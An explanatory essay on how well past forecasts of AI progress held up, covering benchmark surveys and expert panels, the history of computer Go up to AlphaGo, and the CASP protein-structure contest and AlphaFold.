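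The definition of a record can also be unclear. In August 2023, weeks after the second round closed, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. The record differed by almost 15 points depending on whether this result counted. Someone who had helped collect the human scores for MATH objected that the competitions ban calculators and that a short script makes many of the problems much easier. Other readers replied that a tool running on the same hardware is part of the system.

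### Specialists, superforecasters and simple rules

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest in which superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall, shows how the two groups differed on AI. They made their forecasts between June and October. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they had incentives both to be accurate and to argue persuasively. The participants gave these probabilities to the AI results that actually occurred:

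| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but not necessarily because they understood the problems better. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters had failed to predict Minerva and that the experts may simply have heard about it in time, which would explain their advantage on MATH.

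The experts may also have been more optimistic in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median prediction for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

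Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both kinds favour simple rules, so these results do not show that a straight line would have predicted the AI scores. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark.

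### Where one-year forecasts came close

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
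|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts were off by 10 points on average, not much less than the 13.5 points in the first round of Steinhardt's contest. But the forecasters now expected large gains, and large gains mostly occurred. The actual gain on each of these benchmarks was between 0.8 and 1.7 times the expected gain, compared with 7.5 times on MATH and 2.4 times on MMLU in 2022.

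While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-Bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Anyone who answered after that had much less of the year's progress left to predict. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when it listed the result as 66.3%, but the corrected result is twice as far from the forecast.

Forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, and respondents' explanations suggest two causes. Some had not extended the existing trend and said only that the benchmark seemed hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because some argued that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and so forecast a score near the maximum. On RE-Bench, some predictions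 were above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible average score.

The same people did worse on questions without a benchmark. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

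Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. The lowest forecast reflected doubts about biology. Many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that models would not invent new kinds of threat, but they overlooked that a model could also meet the threshold by giving useful help to people with only basic training.

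Even for benchmarks, one good year does not show that forecasters have corrected the errors of 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, started in 2025, regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

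The section had only 15 problems, so the apparent five years of expected progress in a few weeks may overstate the improvement. A reader pointed out that the four leading models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller jump than the percentages suggest. A model with a one-in-five chance on each problem would solve at least five about one time in six. The forecast was still too low, because the record score can't fall and the year had not yet begun.

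In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter gave at least an even chance and another quarter gave no more than 10%, so the median is a poor summary of individual views.

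Some forecasts have overestimated the speed of AI progress. Prieto's review of Metaculus for Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that the site's users expected faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. The later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the figure at 70 to 90%. Most panels of experts and generalists underestimated progress, but moving every forecast date closer would make the forecasts of people who expected exceptional speed even less accurate.

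### Tasks chosen because they are easy to specify

Many problems have no benchmark to extend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made predictions about everyday and creative tasks as well as mathematics. In each of five categories, Cotra chose one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with a chance of about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored all ten as of 13 August, with help from two AI models:

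| Category | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
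| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not done |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, milestones seemed to be arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. The number of successes alone isn't enough to confirm this faster pace. The stated probabilities imply five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive at a steady rate, and Cotra had two clear successes and two arguable ones.

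In the arguable cases, much depends on the wording. AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told Cotra that it could not explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. Every component needed to organise a birthday party seemed to exist, but nobody had documented an AI system organising one from start to finish. One of the two AI models helping with the scoring answered that this had probably happened unreported, and the other answered that it had not happened. Perhaps few parents would go to the trouble and expense of setting up such a system. That explanation is weaker for weddings, because a company could make money from the service.

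In the same set of forecasts, Cotra also extended a measured trend to predict the length of software task that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long the work takes a person. This prediction failed sooner, and by early March the forecast for the whole year already looked too low. A year earlier, according to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's entries in the AI Digest survey had been somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue.

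In a footnote to the August scoring, Cotra warns that the milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them disproportionately easy for AI. The same warning applies to most resolved forecasts, because a question needs a clear test of success before anyone can score it, and developers can use such a test to train and compare their systems. Organising a wedding is harder to turn into a benchmark and harder to practise, because it means negotiating with suppliers and making many small judgments that no one has written down. If forecasters mostly ask about tasks with clear tests, their record will make AI progress look faster than it is on problems without them.

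But a clear test does not guarantee fast progress. Accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images is exactly defined and tracked on a public leaderboard, yet it rose more slowly than the forecasters expected.

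## Go: judging difficulty from the number of positions and the limits of known methods

The board game Go also offers a clear test of success, since a program either beats the best human players or loses to them. By the 2000s there were past results to extrapolate from, but many of the people who predicted when a program would win made little use of them. They reasoned instead from the structure of the game and from what stopped existing programs from playing it well.

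### Why Go looked so much harder than chess

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Smithsonian magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* gives an average of 200 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, compared with about 10⁴³. Go games also last longer than chess games. Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, puts the number of possible move sequences at about 250¹⁵⁰ (roughly 10³⁶⁰) for Go and about 35⁸⁰ (roughly 10¹²⁴) for chess.

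A chess program looks some moves ahead, rather than to the end of the game, and scores the positions it reaches, mainly by counting pieces (one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop). Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, writes in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that its scoring formula was probably no better than a middling amateur at judging a single position. Deep Blue made up for that by scoring 200 million positions a second. Counting stones doesn't work in Go because some of them can't be saved from capture, and finding out which ones takes a separate search.

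A Go program could not search to the end of the game, and it had no good way to score the positions where it stopped. Programmers could not get a scoring formula from the players either. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who spent most of his life working on game programs, notes in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that strong Go players say one side has "better shape" but can't explain or quantify it.

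The number of positions ranked games well by their difficulty for programs. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) lists nine games with their number of positions and the strength of the best programs, from noughts and crosses (perfect play) to full-size Go (strong amateur). Programs' strength differed between the two games in 31 pairs, and in 30 of those pairs they were stronger at the game with fewer positions. In the other pair, programs were superhuman at chess but only level with the best professionals at Go on a 9-by-9 board, which has far fewer positions. This suggests that the lack of a scoring formula for Go also mattered.

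But a ranking doesn't give dates, and the total number of positions doesn't measure how much work a program has to do. Hsu estimated that an exhaustive search of chess would cover about 10⁶⁰ positions, but Deep Blue beat the world champion by looking about 12 moves ahead.

### Random playouts, then learned networks

The first big advance was a method now called Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers began applying around 2005. It removed the need for a formula to score unfinished positions. Starting from the current position, the program follows a promising line of moves, then plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends and the score is easy to count. It records the win or loss for every position along the line, adds one new position to its tree, and repeats this thousands of times. If it wins 73% of the random games that follow move A and 54% of those that follow move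 B, A is probably better.

The same statistics reduce the problem of too many moves. The program gives most of its playouts to moves that are doing well and a few to moves it has rarely tried, so the tree grows deepest below the promising moves. When time runs out, the program usually picks the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts is stronger evidence of a good move than 7 wins in 10.

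Playouts also let programs benefit from faster computers. Extra processing power made little difference to Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. After that it helped again, and many processors could share the work. In 2009 Fuego, a program from Schaeffer and Müller's university, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun in an even game on the small board.

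But random games are a crude guide to who is winning. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that the team trained one on more than 30 million moves by human experts, then improved both by having the system play against itself. The policy network takes a position and assigns a probability to each move, so the search can concentrate on a handful of the 200 possible moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to rely on playouts alone. Even without search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier programs.

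The players could not explain their judgment, but this turned out not to matter, because the networks learned from their moves. Human games were not essential either. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from completely random play, as Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond*. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated the world's top-ranked player, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

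Tree search and neural networks both existed before AlphaGo, and some programmers began using deep networks for Go in late 2014. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American that AlphaGo's main novelty was how DeepMind had combined the two methods.

### What people predicted

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. Any of these could count as the milestone. (Researchers later found strategies that beat superhuman Go programs, so the dates refer to ordinary play.)

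| Forecast made | Forecaster | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| From about 1994 | David Levy | About 2035 |
| 1997 | Piet Hut | Perhaps 2097 or later |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | By 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | 2015 |
| 2012 | Turing centenary audience | Mostly 2022 or later |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | 2024 or later |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling | By 2020 |

Levy's predictions about computer chess were accurate. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. He also correctly predicted that a program would first beat the world champion in 1997. He based his date for Go on the number of moves and on the fact that players didn't explain their reasons for choosing them. He saw no way for programmers to make rapid progress if they couldn't extract the experts' knowledge.

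Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, gave his forecast to The New York Times in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. Smithsonian magazine quotes him as reasoning that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. This was a fact about the programs of the time and included no estimate of how fast they were improving.

Hsu gave the most detailed argument. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips moves that cannot affect the result, which reduces the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root. Searching 12 moves ahead in chess then takes about 4 billion positions instead of 10¹⁹. A second technique, null-move pruning, reduces the number of positions to roughly its square root again. In Go, with 200 choices per turn, the two together would in theory reduce a 12-move search from about 4 × 10²⁷ positions to 200³, or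 8 million.

Scoring each final position might require examining another thousand to a million positions to find out which stones were safe. Hsu therefore wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from better chips, another 100 from running 480 of them together, and another 100 from ten more years of hardware progress.

Hsu's date was right, but programs succeeded by a different method from the one he proposed. *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a post on the blog Numenware, objected that Monte Carlo methods were obviously the most promising direction, and they did become part of the solution. Hsu was right that much more computing would help, but his correct date is weak support for the rest of his argument.

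The 2012 forecast came from a show of hands that June at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's centenary. Thirty-three winners of the association's Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, were due to attend. During a panel, the moderator asked when computers would beat the best Go players. Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, recalled a chess championship around 1980 where everybody but him had been far too optimistic about computers. The moderator then called out dates, starting far in the future and moving closer in ten-year steps. Some people chose ten years, and when one man chose less than ten, the others laughed.

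This show of hands is poor evidence that eminent computer scientists misjudged Go, even though it looks like a striking failure. The moderator didn't make clear whether "ten years" meant "in about ten years" or "within ten years". If it meant the second, the people who chose it were right. Thompson had just warned the audience against optimism, and asking about distant dates first may have pushed the answers later. Many people did not raise a hand, and few of those present worked on Go. Even the man who got it right gave reasons that had little to do with the game, such as progress in analysing facial expressions.

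Coulom's opinion deserves more weight because he had helped invent Monte Carlo tree search and had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs. He spoke to Wired for an article on computer Go, which the American Go E-Journal summarised in *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014). Miles Brundage, then a technology-policy researcher at Arizona State University, describes Coulom's estimate as a decade or more in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016).

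Well before DeepMind announced its result, Brundage and others had said on Twitter that this pessimism was unjustified. Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, had told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage also objects that nobody had polled Go experts systematically, so the claim that they expected a much longer wait rests on selected examples. Hassabis, who led DeepMind, still writes that AlphaGo succeeded a decade earlier than many experts thought possible.

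Some experts were surprised. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian magazine that he had expected to wait another five to ten years, and David Fotland, the author of a leading Go program, called the leap completely unexpected. They said so after the event, but hindsight usually makes people remember an outcome as more predictable than it seemed at the time, so their surprise is credible. After AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui but before it played Lee Sedol, Schaeffer and Fotland both told Scientific American that Lee would win.

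### Extending the trend of one stone a year

Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of stones the weaker player needs as a head start to make the game even. One amateur grade is worth about one stone. The grades run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Professional grades are closer together. Computer-go.info counts each as a third of a stone, which puts the top professional grade at 9 dan on the amateur scale.

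*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected several records of how fast Go programs improved. The Ing Challenge matched the best program each year against strong young players until 2000. The handicap the program needed fell by a little under one stone a year on average, though programs gained four stones in one year and none in three others. Zen, a leading program of the following decade, gained close to one grade a year on the online Go server KGS. This pace fits Grace's later estimate that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, a distance of about 38 grades.

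In June 2012 Zen had a rating of 5 dan on KGS, so the calculation is short:

Years to go = (9 − 5) stones ÷ 1 stone a year = 4

A result from that March supports the starting point. Zen beat one of the world's leading professionals with a four-stone handicap. Under computer-go.info's rules, that handicap counts as 3.5 stones, which puts the program at about 5.5 dan. Rating systems differ by a stone or two, so the estimate could easily have been five years, or anything from two to six, which still gives a date between 2014 and 2018. Yamashita, a Go programmer, made a similar extrapolation in 2011 and expected programs to overtake the best players in four years, which Brundage calls one year off.

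Two years later the trend looked worse. In 2013 Crazy Stone had beaten a professional who had not been a top player for decades, also with four stones, so by this measure the gap had not narrowed since Zen's win. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that progress had slowed in recent years, although they still expected programs to match the best players eventually. At 0.4 stones a year, closing a four-stone gap would take ten years. Coulom may not have calculated his estimate this way, but a programmer who gave more weight to recent results than to the long-term average could reasonably have arrived at it.

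The slowdown ended before AlphaGo's success became public. Facebook's program gained two or three grades within months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Both used neural networks. Go's long-term trend included several such changes of method, with flat stretches between them, so anyone extending it was assuming that new ideas would keep arriving at about the same rate. A forecast based only on the last two or three years would have left out the effect of new ideas.

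### How much a bigger budget contributed

None of the records Grace collected came from a project like DeepMind's. Individuals, pairs of programmers and university groups had written nearly all the leading programs. Google had bought DeepMind for £400 million, according to Levy, and AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, including specialists in computer Go. AlphaGo played Fan Hui using 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which suit neural networks. Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, though Facebook's used 64 GPUs.

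DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware and published the results as Elo ratings, a scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Ratings ranged from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. On 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The single-machine version with eight GPUs was much stronger than either, but Brundage thinks Fan Hui might have won some games against it.

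By that comparison, most of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware, but the smallest version understates the new design's contribution because a program built around neural networks is at a disadvantage with a single GPU. Older programs might not have gained as much from a large cluster. Grace reports that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, and less at higher levels. Going from 36 CPUs to 1,202 is about five doublings, which would add at most 500 points. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster, which would have helped separate the effects of hardware and design.

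The later progress of the smaller programs gives another rough estimate. A forum user reports in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* that Zen, after AlphaGo's success, beat a professional of the sixth grade with a two-stone handicap, which suggests a level of about 6.5 dan. According to computer-go.info, Zen and the program Leela split two even games against professionals of the sixth and third grades in August 2017. These are only three games, but they suggest that the smaller programs were one or two stones below the top level in 2017 and would have reached it in about 2018 or 2019.

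By this estimate, DeepMind's effort brought the milestone forward by two or three years. The true figure may be larger, because DeepMind had published its method and the Japanese company Dwango was sponsoring work on Zen. The 2012 estimate may have been accurate partly by luck, if progress fell behind the trend and DeepMind's spending then made up the difference.

Shortly before the announcement, Brundage (2015) had recommended in *Modeling Progress in AI* that forecasts treat hardware and researchers' effort as separate inputs. On this approach, there is no single "state of the art". The results of a program written by one person for a small cluster are not directly comparable with those of a program written by twenty people for a thousand processors, and a trend line through both mixes the rate of discovery with the size of the budget.

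The same problem can make a forecast look better than it was. In early 2017 Brundage extended the trend in scores on a set of Atari games and predicted that the best median score at the end of the year would be between 300% and 500% of a human tester's. The actual score was 434%. But Brundage notes in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) that the record-holder used far more computing than earlier systems, and that the best score with comparable resources was 223%. His forecast would therefore have been wrong if computing had been held fixed.

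### Two different mistakes

The facts that made Go look intractable are still true. It has far more legal moves than chess, nobody has written a simple formula for who is ahead, and strong players still find good shape hard to explain. Levy treated these facts as obstacles to any program, when they were obstacles to the methods that had worked in chess. Hut similarly judged the game's difficulty by the weakness of 1997 programs. Neither showed that a program had to search most of the moves, or that it could learn judgment only from a player's explanation.

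Levy attributes his mistake to not foreseeing that Hassabis would take on Go. That can't be the whole explanation, because even without DeepMind's work, the trend from 2012 implied a date almost twenty years before Levy's.

The increase in effort devoted to Go better explains Coulom's mistake. He already knew how to avoid the need for a scoring formula, and a decade was a defensible estimate for a field of tiny teams whose progress had slowed. According to Alex Champandard, game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before the announcement generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. They judged tractability correctly, but nobody outside DeepMind could use that judgment to predict a date without knowing that the effort had begun.

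## Protein folding: judging difficulty from decades of slow progress

Coulom had seen perhaps two slow years when he guessed that Go would take another decade. Biologists trying to predict protein shapes had a much longer slow period to judge by, because the best scores on the hardest proteins in their field's main contest hardly moved for about ten years. Eight years after that plateau ended, a program's predictions were often as accurate as laboratory measurements.

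### Predicting a shape and explaining how it forms

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In an experiment first published in 1961, Christian Anfinsen's group chemically unfolded an enzyme from cow pancreas until it stopped working. When they slowly reversed the treatment, about 15% of its activity came back. Eight of the enzyme's amino acids bond in pairs, and only one of the 105 possible pairings is correct. Biologists took the recovery as evidence that the sequence of amino acids contains the information needed to produce the shape, according to *Protein folding 01* (2015), a set of notes from an MIT course. If so, a computer should be able to work out the shape from the sequence.

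Dill and MacCallum (2012), in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, divide the problem into three questions: which physical forces make a sequence take its shape; how the chain finds that shape so quickly, sometimes in microseconds, among an astronomical number of alternatives; and whether a computer can predict the shape from the sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold answers only the third. It can predict a shape correctly without showing how the chain reached it.

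The number of possible shapes a protein could take was an even worse guide to difficulty than the number of board positions was for Go. Real proteins fold without trying every shape, so an exhaustive search was clearly unnecessary.

### The contest and its score

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Laboratories supply proteins whose shapes they have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. The organisers release the sequences, research groups send in predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements. Nobody can adjust a method to fit the measurements because they are not yet public.

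The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the score as the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

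If 30% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 70% within 4 and 90% within 8, the score is 60. A prediction with a low score can still be useful. One entry in 2018 scored only 34 because its local details were wrong, but it followed the general path of the chain well. According to Dill and MacCallum, predictions above about 85 are good enough to interpret how a protein works or to start looking for a drug. Somewhere above 90, errors in the measurements start to limit the score. But the score is an average over the whole protein, so a prediction can score well and still be wrong in the small pocket where a drug would bind.

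Scores also depend on which proteins are in the contest. If a target has a relative of known shape, a program can use the relative as a template and adjust it. "Free-modelling" targets are harder because they have no detectable relative of this kind. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that CASP targets are mostly harder than a protein picked at random from the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of measured shapes.

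### From the plateau to AlphaFold 2

Predictions improved between 1994 and 2002. The Protein Data Bank grew from about 1,600 structures to 19,000, and search tools got better at finding distantly related proteins. For proteins without a template, researchers developed fragment assembly. This method cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces, looks up the shapes that similar pieces take in known proteins, and searches for a combination that scores well on a formula for realistic shapes.

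The organisers then saw a pause in progress on new shapes in 2002 and only modest improvement in 2004. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who entered the contest, plotted the best free-modelling scores and described the roughly ten years before 2012 as basically flat.

The next advance came from using evolutionary data. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and one mutates, the other often has to change too or the protein will fall apart. A program can line up thousands of related sequences and look for positions that change together, which are probably close in space. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (Outeiral, 2026) dates the idea to 1994. It didn't work well for a long time because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also appear to change together, even if they don't touch. Around 2011, researchers found statistical methods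 that could separate direct from indirect links, given enough related sequences.

These methods barely helped in the 2014 contest, because most free-modelling targets had few known relatives. The gain was large in 2016. By then, some groups were also using neural networks to process all the pairs at once and correct the list of probable contacts.

DeepMind entered in 2018 with the first AlphaFold. Other programs mostly predicted whether two amino acids were in contact, usually meaning less than 8 ångströms apart. AlphaFold's network gave a probability for each possible distance. DeepMind then turned the probabilities into an energy, which in simplified form is:

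Energy = −Σ ln [P(distance, given the related sequences) / P(distance, in general)]

The sum is over all pairs. If the network assigns a 60% chance to a distance that such pairs have 10% of the time, placing the pair at that distance lowers the energy by ln 6, or about 1.8. The program starts from a rough shape and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction lowers the total. DeepMind's team began with more complicated methods, including fragment assembly, and found halfway through the contest that this simple descent was enough.

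AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, no longer needed a separate folding step. One part of the network passes information back and forth between the related sequences and a table of amino-acid pairs. A second part turns the result into atomic coordinates, and the program feeds its output back in several times to refine it. DeepMind trained the parts together, so it could use errors in the final shape to improve every stage.

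AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 on the 23 free-modelling targets in 2020 by another measure, the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. The next best group averaged 0.61, according to *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the methods. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped assess the contest, call the result astonishing after half a century of sustained effort had not solved the problem.

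### What specialists had expected

What specialists wrote before DeepMind announced the result gives little support for the claim that it came decades before many people in the field would have predicted. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, made that claim at the time of the announcement. If he was right, this would be one of the largest known errors in judging a problem's tractability.

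Few experts gave dates. *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?*, a 2007 review published in the middle of the plateau, gives none in its abstract, which describes structure prediction as already "quite good". Dill and MacCallum were more reserved in 2012. They judged that only about 10% of contest targets had predictions scoring above 85, and that overall progress had slowed since 2004. They also rejected the question of whether the problem was "solved yet", because protein folding had become a whole field of research. But they named the prediction of contacts from sequences as one development likely to improve accuracy, and it did so in 2016.

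The earliest dated forecast here is in the MIT course notes. On 5 February 2015, Jonathan King, who taught the course, said that protein structure would be predictable from sequence alone within 5 to 10 years. AlphaFold 2 appeared almost six years later.

AlQuraishi made the most careful forecast, days after the 2018 contest. He wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the problem might count as solved in two more contests, or four years, at an average score of about 85. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and he suspected that people had left the contest a little too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. AlphaFold 2 reached roughly that score in two years, so AlQuraishi was too cautious, but by years rather than decades.

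AlQuraishi's essay did suggest that a different problem could take 20 years to solve. AlphaFold needs many related sequences, so it is less informative about a single mutated protein or an invented one, and he saw no sign of progress on predicting those. He also saw no detectable progress towards the accuracy of about 1 ångström that drug designers need around a binding pocket. Someone who remembers specialists talking about decades may be remembering forecasts for these harder tasks.

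These are only a few texts, and nobody seems to have surveyed the field before 2018. As with AI forecasts in general, sceptics may have written less, and laboratory scientists who didn't follow the contest may have expected a much longer wait. The 2020 result did surprise people, but the forecasts specialists wrote after contact prediction began to work were off by a couple of years at most.

### Whether the problem is solved

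John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. He meant the shapes of single proteins, and later contests support him. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2024 contest, the best score was at least 90 for 33 of the 54 single proteins or parts of proteins that the assessors scored. Most of the rest came from proteins more than 500 amino acids long. Average accuracy had hardly changed since 2022, probably because predictions for most proteins already agreed with experiments as closely as the experiments allow.

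Results were much less even on other tasks:

| Task | Best results in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Several proteins bound together | About 0.8 out of 1 for predicted contacts, after a huge gain in 2022 |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor on three of eight |
| RNA, a relative of DNA | Poor unless a related structure was known |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | Better than older methods, but often short of experimental accuracy |
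| Molecules that switch between shapes | Mostly poor without templates, on a small sample |

*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* still describes predicting the structures of protein complexes as an unsolved challenge. More than 30% of the targets were very hard, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Success on RNA depends on the standard used. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* finds that predictions for many single RNA molecules had the right overall layout, a much lower bar than matching an experiment.

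The failures are fairly consistent with how AlphaFold works. An antibody and its target have not evolved together as partners, so their sequences contain no matching changes to show where they touch. For RNA, Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely problem is having far fewer known structures to train on.

Dill and MacCallum ended their 2012 review with nine unsolved problems. One was consistently predicting structures to high accuracy, which AlphaFold 2 largely solved for single proteins. Others were how tightly drugs bind to proteins, which routes a chain takes as it folds, and what shapes disordered proteins take. Many such problems remain, as Moult told Randolph (2026) in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, but DeepMind has moved most of the team to other work.

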